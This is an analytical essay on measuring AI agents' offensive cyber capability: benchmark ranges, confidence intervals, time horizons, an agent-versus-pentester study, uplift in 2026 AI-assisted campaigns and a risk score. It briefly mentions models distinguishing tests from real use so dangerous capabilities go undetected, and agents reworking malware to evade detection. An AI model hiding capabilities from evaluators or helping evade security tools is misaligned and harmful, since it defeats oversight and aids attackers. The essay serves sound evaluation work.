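By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI also tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. On AISI's shorter tasks, which test single skills, it matched models released only four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the same month, AISI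 and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

Irregular's more recent *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses different tests to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One is FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware without planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
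| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra did better at every level except Elite, and this pattern is stronger evidence of progress than the result at any single level. But both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so Irregular's labels don't quite match how hard the challenges are for these models. The Hard result alone therefore doesn't show that Astra can handle most attacks below that level.

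### What ten runs can show

Ten runs are few. If a model's true success rate is 45%, it will still finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small numbers of runs, a good choice is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

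Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When no run succeeds, the simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), would wrongly put Opus 4.6's true success rate at exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

| Model | Runs completed | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
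| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31 and 60%, so both could have the same true success rate. But two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the results is statistically significant, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the versions were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence of it.

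Equal results don't prove equal ability. GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview both finished three runs, but their true completion rates could be 15% and 55%. The difference between Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview is much more reliable, because a split of zero to six would occur only about 1% of the time if the two were equally capable.

An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. At $85 a run, the 84 runs for two models would cost about $7,100. A government institute can afford that, but testers often have several models and ranges to cover. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, or about nine runs per model on each range.

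The intervals describe only how a model's results vary on this one network. A model whose training happened to cover the software on "The Last Ones" well could complete it in 60% of runs and fail on most other networks of similar difficulty. More runs on the same range would not reveal this, so models would also have to be tested on other ranges.

### Steps completed and full completion

Counting steps gives more information from a small number of runs than counting full completions, because it distinguishes a run that stops at step 25 from one that stops at step 5. The early Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 completed 0 of 10, which is not a clear difference. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, suggests more clearly that Mythos Preview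 got further.

Most of the difference between the averages for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. In the runs it didn't finish, Mythos Preview therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average.

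Small gains in reliability can also greatly increase how often a model completes the whole attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success and a failed step ends the attack. A model with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would complete 30% of its runs, and one with a 98.4% chance would complete 60%. The number of completed attacks would double, even though the success rate per step differed by only about two percentage points.

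The steps vary in difficulty and come in a fixed order, so when a model gets stuck, the test can't measure how it would have done on later steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that one can't tell from the record of steps whether a model lacks the technical skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. Similarly, the early Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range focused on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems.

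Which measure to use depends on what an attacker wants. An attacker who needs full control gains little from completing 31 of 32 steps, but one who wants passwords might get them halfway through. Reporting the completion rate and the number of steps reached in every run is better than reporting only an average.

### Time horizons

A range has one length, so it can't show how performance changes as tasks get longer. The time horizon measures this by finding the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The method comes from METR, which uses it for software tasks.

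To estimate a time horizon, an evaluator assigns each task the time a human expert would need and has the model attempt all of them. A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the chance of success, is then fitted to the results:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 33% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. If k were 2, the 80% horizon would be two hours and the 50% horizon would still be four. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would therefore be misleading.

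A time horizon describes tasks by how long they take human experts, not how long they take the model. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task. Its time horizon would be the same whether it finished such a task in three minutes or an hour, so an evaluator would have to measure its time to objective in the same test to find out how fast it is. A 16-minute horizon also doesn't mean that the model can work for only 16 minutes without help.

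AISI measured how long human experts took on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but their growth rate from model to model would stay the same. An error in the times for only the long tasks would also distort the growth rate.

There are also few long tasks. In May 2026, only six tasks in AISI's set took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. The curve can't show where success falls off unless a model fails some tasks, so tests that it almost always passes can establish little more than a minimum for the length of task it can complete.

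### How fast the horizons have grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. These doubling times correspond to annual growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than both trends predicted. AISI considers it unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

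The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, but it does depend on the token budget. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens for its estimates, partly because success rates without a cap are too high for the method to work. With 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% horizon rises from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper. If a horizon doubled every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months.

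The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI had in May, so it seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the data. But the direction of the effect is well supported. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, so a small token budget runs out on the longest tasks first.

Other studies also found rapid growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals. Lyptus estimates that the horizon for offensive cyber tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. These studies use different tasks, budgets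 and periods, so the gap between 4.2 and 5.7 months is not evidence that software skills are growing faster than cyber skills.

### AI agents against professional testers

Most time-horizon estimates compare a model's performance with the time people take on tasks built for testing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) instead tested people and agents on the same live network, which belonged to a large university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. All participants had a student's access rights.

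The ten professionals each received $2,000, and the researchers asked for at least ten hours of work. The agents included ARTEMIS (not to be confused with ARTEX), a framework the researchers built. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that creates specialised agents as needed and a separate component that checks findings before submission. The researchers ran two versions for 16 hours each, one using GPT-5 and the other using several models, and counted the first ten hours.

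Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. A critical flaw was worth eight severity points and a low-severity flaw two. Participants scored more for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming that it existed.

| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
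| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS, using several models, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third if ranked by number of valid findings, because two professionals had 13 each. The scoring did not deduct points for false reports, which ARTEMIS submitted more often than the professionals did. In one case, it treated a redirect back to the login page as a successful login.

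The three systems that used GPT-5 scored between 19.4 and 53.2, which shows how much the framework matters. The gap arose partly because Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours. Testing only on Cybench, a set of short, self-contained security puzzles, would have hidden the framework's effect. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

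ARTEMIS could also work on several leads at once, running up to eight agents at a time and 2.8 on average. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have sent an agent to investigate it immediately. The professionals were better with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten found a serious flaw that required using one, and ARTEMIS missed it.

The researchers then tested the effect of human help by giving ARTEMIS hints, in varying detail, about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it often had the skill to exploit a flaw but didn't know where to look. An attacker who knows a company well could supply that kind of hint, so a test without human help may understate what an operator and an agent can do together.

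The study's best-known cost comparison, $18 an hour for ARTEMIS against $60 for a professional, uses the GPT-5 version, which beat only half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The comparison also changes when cost is measured per valid finding, assuming each professional worked ten hours at $60 an hour.

| Cost per valid finding | Without checking | With an hour's checking per submission |
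| --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $66 | $139 |
| Professionals | $87 | $149 |

The hour of checking, also priced at $60, is an assumption, but it shows how false reports can use up most of the savings. A criminal who can test a finding by trying to use it may need much less time.

The ranking is uncertain because each version of ARTEMIS was run only once, and the results from "The Last Ones" show how much two runs of the same model can differ. The highest-scoring professional had also studied the network's public side before the test. Still, the study is good evidence that agents could compete with professionals on a real network in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

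### What tests leave out and campaigns leave uncontrolled

Tests can make an attack look easier than it is. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and triggering an alarm carries no penalty. Suppose each of its 32 steps carried a 3% chance that a defender would notice and end the attack. Only 38% of attacks would escape notice, and a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 23%. The university network had real defences, but its IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. Neither test covers choosing a victim or selling the data, and "The Last Ones" doesn't require the agent to find a way in from outside.

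Tests can also make attackers look weaker than they are. A real operator can switch models, drop a difficult target for an easier one, or step in when the agents get stuck. AISI uses a simple agent framework, and the agents' results were still improving at 100 million tokens. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

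Real campaigns include the conditions that controlled tests leave out, but nobody holds those conditions constant. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 both used the ARTEX framework, but their reported success differed greatly. The difference could be due to their targets, their instructions to the agents, the passwords they already held or how CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted successes. The shared framework can't explain it, and the public figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

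Attackers also choose which system to use on which target, and this can make the better system look worse. Suppose model A succeeds against 20% of well-defended companies and 60% of poorly defended ones, while model B succeeds against 10% and 50%. A is better against both. But if an operator uses A on 90 well-defended companies and 10 poorly defended ones, and B on 10 well-defended companies and 90 poorly defended ones, A succeeds 24 times and B succeeds 46 times. An analyst who compared only the totals would conclude that B is almost twice as good. Comparing the models separately for each kind of target would correct this, if the analyst knows how well defended each company was.

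## Judging whether a campaign shows more than routine automation

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. An analyst can't observe the same campaign both with and without AI agents, so has to estimate what would have happened without the agents. Speed and a long list of victims don't prove uplift, since the Slammer worm had both and used no AI.

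A workable test has five steps:

1. Find a baseline, meaning attacks without AI agents on similar targets with the same goal.
2. Compare confirmed results per operator hour.
3. Check whether success per target and the difficulty of the targets held up.
4. Look for adaptation that no fixed script would show.
5. Ask whether the operator could have done it unaided.

Attackers without AI agents still use scanners and scripts, which were apparently enough for those who broke into more than 400 organisations through SharePoint in five days. An analyst who compares agents only with people typing commands will credit AI with gains that scripts made possible years ago.

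### One person against a team of four

Suppose four people attack ten company networks without AI and breach two in a total of 400 operator hours. One person with AI agents attacks 60 similar networks and breaches six in 40 hours.

| | Four people | One person with agents | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks attacked | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Confirmed breaches | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator hours | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |
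| Networks attacked per operator hour | 0.025 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Breaches per network attacked | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Breaches per operator hour | 0.005 | 0.15 | 30 |

The thirtyfold gain in the last row is the product of the two ratios above it, 60 and 0.5. All of it came from attacking more networks per hour of human work, since the agents succeeded half as often against each one. This shows greater operational capacity but no sign of greater skill. An attacker who will take any victim should prefer the agents, but one who needs a particular company's files would have twice the chance with the team.

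Both ratios are uncertain because the counts are small. If breaches happen independently and at a steady hourly rate, the 95% range for the thirtyfold gain is about 5 to 300, and even a fivefold gain would be large. The halving, however, could easily be luck. If the team and the agents had the same chance against every network, the team would still get at least two of the eight breaches about 32% of the time.

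The result also depends on which hours the analyst counts. If the lone attacker spent 200 hours building the agent framework and used it only once, the total is 240 hours and the gain falls from thirtyfold to fivefold. If the attacker uses the framework for ten campaigns, each campaign's share is 20 hours and the gain is twentyfold. The analyst has to count the team's preparation the same way.

A different baseline could shrink the gain much further. Suppose one person with a scanner and a collection of known exploits would have breached four of the same 60 networks in the same 40 hours. Compared with that routine automation, the agents' gain would be a factor of 1.5 instead of 30. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one measures what the agents added to tools that attackers already had.

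Networks described as similar can also differ in how hard they are to breach. If 30 of the 60 networks had an unpatched server facing the Internet and all six breaches were among those, the agents succeeded against 20% of the easy targets and none of the hard ones. If one of the team's two breaches was of a well-defended network, the agents carried out the easier kind of attack on more victims but did not show that they could carry out the harder kind.

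The second step counts confirmed results because AI can increase output without increasing results. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online after official patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, came out on 21 October. Counting exploits published per hour would have suggested an enormous gain, but none of them worked, and the security community had to check each one.

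### Adaptation and difficulty

Adaptation can help tell an agent from a script, but to judge whether a campaign went beyond routine automation, the analyst needs to know whether the attack would have failed without it. An agent may change its approach five times and then exploit a flaw that any scanner would have found on the first pass.

One of the Cairn operator's break-ins probably depended on adaptation. NDTV reports that the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel. They discovered a subtle flaw in how it processed data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that the server was running their commands. A scanner can list related systems, but hours of experiments on an unfamiliar panel are much harder to script. Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, who observed the campaign, said it was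 "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond people who can only run other people's tools.

In a comparable case, Help Net Security reports that a Vapor Panda agent combined two separate flaws to reach internal data in a pharmaceutical company's cloud, then escalated its access to an administrator account.

The researchers chose these cases because they found them worth describing, so the cases don't show how often adaptation mattered. To find out, an investigator could check which flaws each victim had and count the victims whose flaws a public scanner would have detected and exploited. If that was true of 80 out of 100 breached sites, adaptation could explain at most 20 of the breaches.

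Agents can also adapt constantly without doing anything difficult. Unit 42 studied CL-STA-1238, another campaign that used Cairn, and considers it, with moderate confidence, to be intelligence collection linked to China. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access to or took data from ten of them. They often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, and the model chose each action based on what it had confirmed so far.

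No fixed script works like that. But the campaign exploited old weaknesses, such as poor passwords, exposed cloud services and flaws that had been public for years. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity. The campaign passes the test's fourth step but shows no gain in difficulty at the third.

The attackers also seem to have compared models. They used the more capable DeepSeek V4 Pro to retry some targets that V4 Flash had failed to breach. An analyst should count each such target once, with two attempts, because counting it twice would make the weaker model's failures look like separate, unbreached targets.

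Uniform reports are weak evidence of whether a campaign went beyond routine automation. According to NDTV, TrendAI took the identical format of the 44-agent operation's reports as a sign of a structured, automated process, but a conventional scanner also produces every report in the same format. An analyst would have to check whether the steps behind the reports differed from one organisation to the next.

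### What the operator could have done unaided

The same six breaches can represent different kinds of uplift, because agents can save an expert time or give a novice a new ability. If the lone attacker in the example is an expert who can work at the team's rate by hand, 40 hours without agents would have produced 0.2 breaches on average, so the agents added 5.8. If the attacker is a novice who would have breached nothing, the agents added six. These numbers are almost the same, but the expert could have reached six breaches alone with about 1,200 hours of work, whereas the novice might never have reached six.

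In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, the FBI's San Diego office wrote that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. The post doesn't explain how the bureau judged the attackers' expertise. A short, vague instruction is weak evidence that an attacker lacks expertise, since an expert with a capable agent has no reason to write a long one. Anthropic writes only that operators who set general goals, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did, "may not" understand each target's systems.

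Better evidence comes from what operators did before they had agents, what they corrected and what they supplied. The lone operator Unit 42 caught using a DeepSeek model got both of his confirmed results by hand, so he had some skill of his own. In CL-STA-1238, one task against a semiconductor equipment supplier included the addresses of the supplier's remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several sites. Somebody had gathered these in advance, so whatever the agents achieved with them was only partly due to AI.

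The attackers' identity also matters. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) noted that independent agencies had not confirmed this, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". If Anthropic is right, the group could probably have found people to do the same work, so the agents mainly saved labour. If the attackers were a few independent criminals, the agents may have made the campaign possible.

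### Four campaigns side by side

The table gives figures for three campaigns that used AI agents and one worm that did not. An empty cell means nobody has published a usable figure.

| | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda | Cairn operator | Slammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Espionage | Espionage | Lasting access to online shops | Copying itself |
| Targets attempted | About 30 organisations | More than 200 organisations | More than 1,200 websites | Random Internet addresses |
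| Break-ins | A handful | 9 with confirmed further activity, about 140 including moderate confidence | More than 100 companies | About 75,000 machines or more |
| Period | | 11 days, still active at the end | About three weeks | Ten minutes for 90% of vulnerable machines |
| Delegated share | 80–90% of "tactical work" | | | 0% |
| Human decision points | Perhaps 4–6 per target | | | 0 after release |
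| Model use | | 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion | About $5,000, estimated | None |
| Operator hours | | | | |

The row for operator hours is empty throughout, so nobody outside these groups can calculate results per operator hour for any of the four.

One campaign can rank above another if it did at least as well on every relevant measure and better on at least one. The comparison has to use the same units and definition of success, and the targets have to be comparable. If the figures are ranges, they shouldn't overlap.

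By this rule, Vapor Panda ranks above GTG-1002 in the number of organisations attacked. Both groups spied on governments and technology companies, both counts are of organisations, and Vapor Panda's is nearly seven times as large. Their success rates can't be ranked under the rule. If GTG-1002's "handful" was five, it succeeded against about 17% of its targets, which falls between Vapor Panda's two figures of 4.5% and 70%. The groups can't be ranked by delegated share either, because CrowdStrike published no such figure for Vapor Panda.

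The Cairn operator can't be ranked above or below Vapor Panda. The operator attacked six times as many targets, but they were websites, mostly of online shops, and a shop's website is usually easier to break into than a foreign ministry. Even the two Cairn campaigns are hard to compare. CL-STA-1238 succeeded against 10 of 19 organisations, or 53%, and the Cairn operator against roughly 8% of websites. But Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or removal of data as success, whereas the Cairn operator's agents had to run code on a server to succeed. The attackers in CL-STA-1238 also attacked far fewer targets and had prepared at least one of them by hand.

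Slammer leads on machines reached, speed and lack of human intervention. It is a useful check on any proposed ranking, because a method that ranks Slammer first is measuring how fast an attack spread.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic divides uplift into speed, scale and depth but doesn't give units for them. An analyst can use the earlier measures for the first two, recording speed as the reduction in time to objective and scale as the increase in targets per operator. Depth is harder to define because Anthropic writes of attackers working across a "deeper surface area" and also of greater depth of knowledge. It could mean how far into a network attackers get or how difficult a problem they can solve, and an analyst should record these separately.

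In the invented case, the number of networks attacked per operator hour, the measure of scale, grew sixtyfold, but depth did not increase. Speed is unknown because operator hours don't measure how long each breach took from start to finish.

Increases in speed and scale can also reflect the same gain. If agents finish each target in half the time and the operator uses the time saved to attack twice as many targets, the campaign's output has doubled. Multiplying the two increases would wrongly give a fourfold gain.

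Depth is the most interesting of the three, because worms and scripts already offered speed and scale. Anthropic's clearest example is the hacktivist GTG-50029, who used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for building websites. The exploit worked against at least four victims. Anthropic nevertheless writes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. Both statements can be true if exploiting a new flaw of a familiar kind doesn't count as a new technique, but very little would count as new under that definition.

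Another problem with Anthropic's definition of uplift is that it describes uplift both as a boost in capability and as how much more harm was caused with AI than without, even though harm also depends on how well the victim has prepared.

Either version needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anthropic estimates that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. Its investigators are well placed to judge that, but the estimate is their judgement rather than a measured comparison.

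### ARiES, a score from 0 to 100

The measures could be combined into one number, and Anthropic has done something similar with its AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied the score to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

ARiES adds three signals: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero, even though a security team would want to know about that person early. Adding the signals avoids this problem, but very different cases can reach the same total. The points below are invented.

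| | Account A | Account B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat profile | 35 | 10 |
| Model's contribution | 5 | 35 |
| Impact | 20 | 15 |
| **Total** | **60** | **60** |

Account A could belong to an experienced group that barely needed the model, and account B to a beginner who depended on it. If so, only B got much help from the model. Guru and colleagues write that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Such scores are sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first. But they also present the scores as a way to assess how much AI helped, and only one of the three signals measures that directly.

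The number of different techniques for which an account used the model is a poor guide to its score. The two correlated only weakly (r = 0.27), so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (r² = 0.07). The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30, but several low-risk accounts used more than that.

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the way its agents linked the techniques into one continuous operation. MITRE's catalogue has no entries for this kind of linking. Their explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and covers only one case. GTG-1002 also received the maximum score of 100, so a campaign with twice its capacity would score the same.

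They also checked for circularity, because technical sophistication is part of the score and would correlate with the total even if it were unrelated to the other parts. Its correlation with the other parts alone was weak (r = 0.28). Removing it from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and hardly changed the rest, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

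A total score always correlates strongly with the same score minus one small part, so the 0.96 offers limited reassurance. If technical sophistication had consisted of random numbers with a standard deviation 29% as large as that of the rest of the score, the correlation would still have been about 0.96 (1 ÷ √(1 + 0.29²)). The check shows that the ranking depends little on technical sophistication, but it can't show whether the ranking is right.

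Guru and colleagues call using AI to move between machines inside a network the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, but this finding may also be circular. The 54 accounts that used AI this way had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The researchers also write that such activities carry the highest risk weight in their scoring. If those weights feed into the accounts' scores, they partly explain the higher average. A better test would compare the scores with an independent measure, such as the number of networks each attacker demonstrably breached.

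The choice of accounts may also have distorted the results. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts and selected those for which it had enough detail to classify the techniques. Suppose 100 accounts divide evenly among the four combinations of few or many techniques and low or high risk, so that the number of techniques has no relation to risk. If investigators write detailed summaries for all except the 25 with few techniques and low risk, those 25 are left out of the sample. Among the remaining 75, every account with few techniques is high-risk, compared with only half of those with many, so selection alone has created a negative correlation. The true link between techniques and risk could therefore be stronger than 0.27.

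Selection also affects the trend that Guru and colleagues report, in which the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

### Familiar methods and more victims

The organisations that published the 2026 cases largely agree that small teams attacked more targets, and did so faster, using methods that defenders already knew. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. CrowdStrike expects ARTEX to let "small teams" expand quickly to many targets, National Law Review reports. Anthropic describes the attacks as familiar but argues that their economics have changed.

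Google's language became much stronger during the autumn. In September it wrote of "a gradual maturation of tradecraft", according to Help Net Security. In the title of its November report, it said that agentic activity had crossed "a Significant Threshold". But Google also found that the intrusions worked the same way as before, so the threshold concerns how much the agents do without a person rather than how difficult the attacks are.

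Google's own count of exploits for undisclosed flaws fits this reading less well. It rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. Finding such flaws takes skill, and a rise of this size is unlikely to be chance. But the count doesn't show whether AI found the flaws, and one month is a short period to compare with a yearly average.

### The missing human baseline

All of these organisations compare the campaigns with what people could have done, but none has published results from a matched group of people attempting the same work. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's claim that GTG-1002 worked at a pace "impossible for human operators to match". That is surely true of the rate of requests, but it doesn't show that a human team would have breached fewer of the 30 organisations than the handful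 GTG-1002 did.

In the campaign Kaspersky describes, people did the early work and an agent did the later work. Their performance is hard to compare because they did different tasks and the agent started from access that the people had already gained.

Vapor Panda is a better candidate. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to CrowdStrike, the group has targeted organisations since 2021 but was first seen using AI tools in October 2026. If CrowdStrike has records of the earlier attacks, it could compare the group's activity before and after that date. The group's move into new sectors suggests a real change. CrowdStrike could show how large that change was by publishing how many organisations the group attacked in a typical 11 days before October.

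CrowdStrike would have to compare only the attacks that it could have detected in both periods, to avoid mistaking better visibility for uplift. Its October figures draw on transcripts of the agents' work, which list targets that its own software might never have detected, while its earlier records presumably come mostly from victims.

A comparison group would help separate the effect of AI from other changes. Suppose one group went from 10 targets to 200 after it adopted agents, while a similar group without agents went from 10 to 20 in the same months because a widespread flaw had appeared. The flaw alone would explain a doubling, so the agents account for about a tenfold gain out of the first group's twentyfold increase.

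A controlled trial would be cleaner still. Researchers could recruit operators of similar skill, randomly assign them to work with agents or ordinary tools, and count confirmed results per hour on the same simulated networks. The university test of ARTEMIS came fairly close because it put people and agents on the same network. But it compared agents with professionals, rather than professionals with and without agents, so it couldn't measure how much agents help an operator.

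### Stealth against speed

Google writes that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also finds them fast but noisy. If attackers work faster but are more likely to be detected, results per operator hour could overstate how much they benefit.

Noise matters more the longer an attacker needs to stay. Suppose a person needs 12 hours to steal a database and has a 2% chance of being detected in each hour, while an agent needs two hours and has a 10% chance in each. The person has a 78% chance of finishing undetected (0.98¹²) and the agent an 81% chance (0.9²). The agent's hourly risk is five times as high, but its total risk is slightly lower because it finishes sooner. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year would almost certainly be detected with the agent's hourly risk.

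The evidence for noisy agents also comes from campaigns that somebody noticed. If some groups run quiet agents, they are the ones least likely to appear in Google's data. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, tried to avoid detection by using agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rework the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic says this lets attackers outpace defenders "at least in theory", so it may not have worked as well as the group hoped.

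Google expects the trade-off to weaken. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google forecast sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its 16 November 2026 report, or between mid-February and mid-May 2027. To check the part of the forecast about stealth, an analyst would need to record how long each intrusion went unnoticed and whether the attacker reached the goal before anyone noticed.

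### The best human attackers

Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told NDTV on the sidelines of a conference that state attackers who experiment with AI are "still far away from the best humans". He gave no measurements. iTnews reported that Rohit Nambiar of Google called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids" (script kiddies).

Nambiar's description counts against a gain in difficulty but supports uplift. If unsophisticated attackers got into even nine organisations on a list that included foreign ministries and defence companies, the agents may have given them capabilities they lacked. CrowdStrike, which considers Vapor Panda a state-linked espionage group, would presumably attribute more of the result to the operators.

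Even if Butts is right about the best human attackers, attackers as a whole could still become much more dangerous, because those experts are few and each can attack only so many targets. An expert who attacks four targets a year and breaches half of them gets into two, while agents that attack 200 and breach 5% get into ten. More attempts help only if the agents have some chance of success. If a ministry's defences stop everything the agents can do, an attacker who wants its files still needs an expert.
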